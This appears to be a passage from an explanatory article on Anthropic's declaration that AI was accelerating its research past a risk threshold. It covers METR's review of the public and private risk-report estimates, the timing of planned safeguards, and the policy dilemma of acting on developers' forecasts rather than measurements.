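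The assessment also surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier soon afterwards.

Anthropic may have crossed the threshold months before it said so. In its public risk report in August, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

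In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed what it called an early-warning threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private report, and believed the public version had understated the speed-up. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published version in early November that it had.

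The difference between 1.97 and just over two matters little in practice, because the uncertainty in the estimate is many times larger. With either figure, a planner who accepted a 10% risk of being late would have wanted safeguards working by July. Describing the estimate as "less than two" indicated whether the company had probably crossed the threshold, but a planner needed to know the probability that it had.

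Anthropic's planned safeguards for this threshold included security research, comprehensive monitoring of AI development inside the company, and the jailbreak-finding method. Anthropic finished the method on October 6, five weeks before it declared the threshold met but 12 weeks after the date by which METR thought the company might have crossed it. If the project had taken until its target date, it would have finished more than seven weeks after the declaration.

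Outsiders cannot yet check the forecast behind the declaration, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it. Its forecasts for future models were also among the evidence it did not allow METR to publish.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, calls the general problem an *evidence dilemma*. AI can advance so quickly that governments have to decide how to respond to a risk before they have much evidence of it. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to prevent the harm if AI capabilities jump suddenly.

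The main argument for acting on forecasts is that measurements often come too late to start work on safeguards that take a long time to put in place. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards, which suggests that even the company with the best view of the data can be slow to see a change.

However, a measurement is much easier to verify than a forecast. If a rule is based on measured ability, an outside tester can repeat the tests. A developer subject to a rule based on forecasts can adjust its assumptions until they give the answer it prefers. It might want to forecast slow progress to avoid expensive safeguards, or fast progress to impress investors.

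Early action can also lock in the wrong safeguards. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting limits on risk, rather than fixed lists of measures, would help companies avoid committing to particular safeguards too early. Sometimes waiting does no harm. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found the evidence inadequate to support the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. METR later agreed with that conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release.

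These arguments support requiring less evidence to start building a safeguard than to restrict what customers can do with a model. Building one takes some money and staff time, and the developer can stop if the forecast changes, so a forecast is usually enough to justify starting. Restrictions burden many people, so they call for stronger evidence about the model itself. Anthropic roughly followed this pattern with its biology safeguards. It began building them well before it had a model that might need them, and switched them on when its tests could no longer rule out the danger.

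Governments that want to act on developers' forecasts need a way to judge how accurate they are. The EU Code could help, because signatories give their estimates and assumptions to the EU's AI Office. If the office compares those estimates with what happens, it will gradually build a record of how far ahead each developer can forecast reliably.
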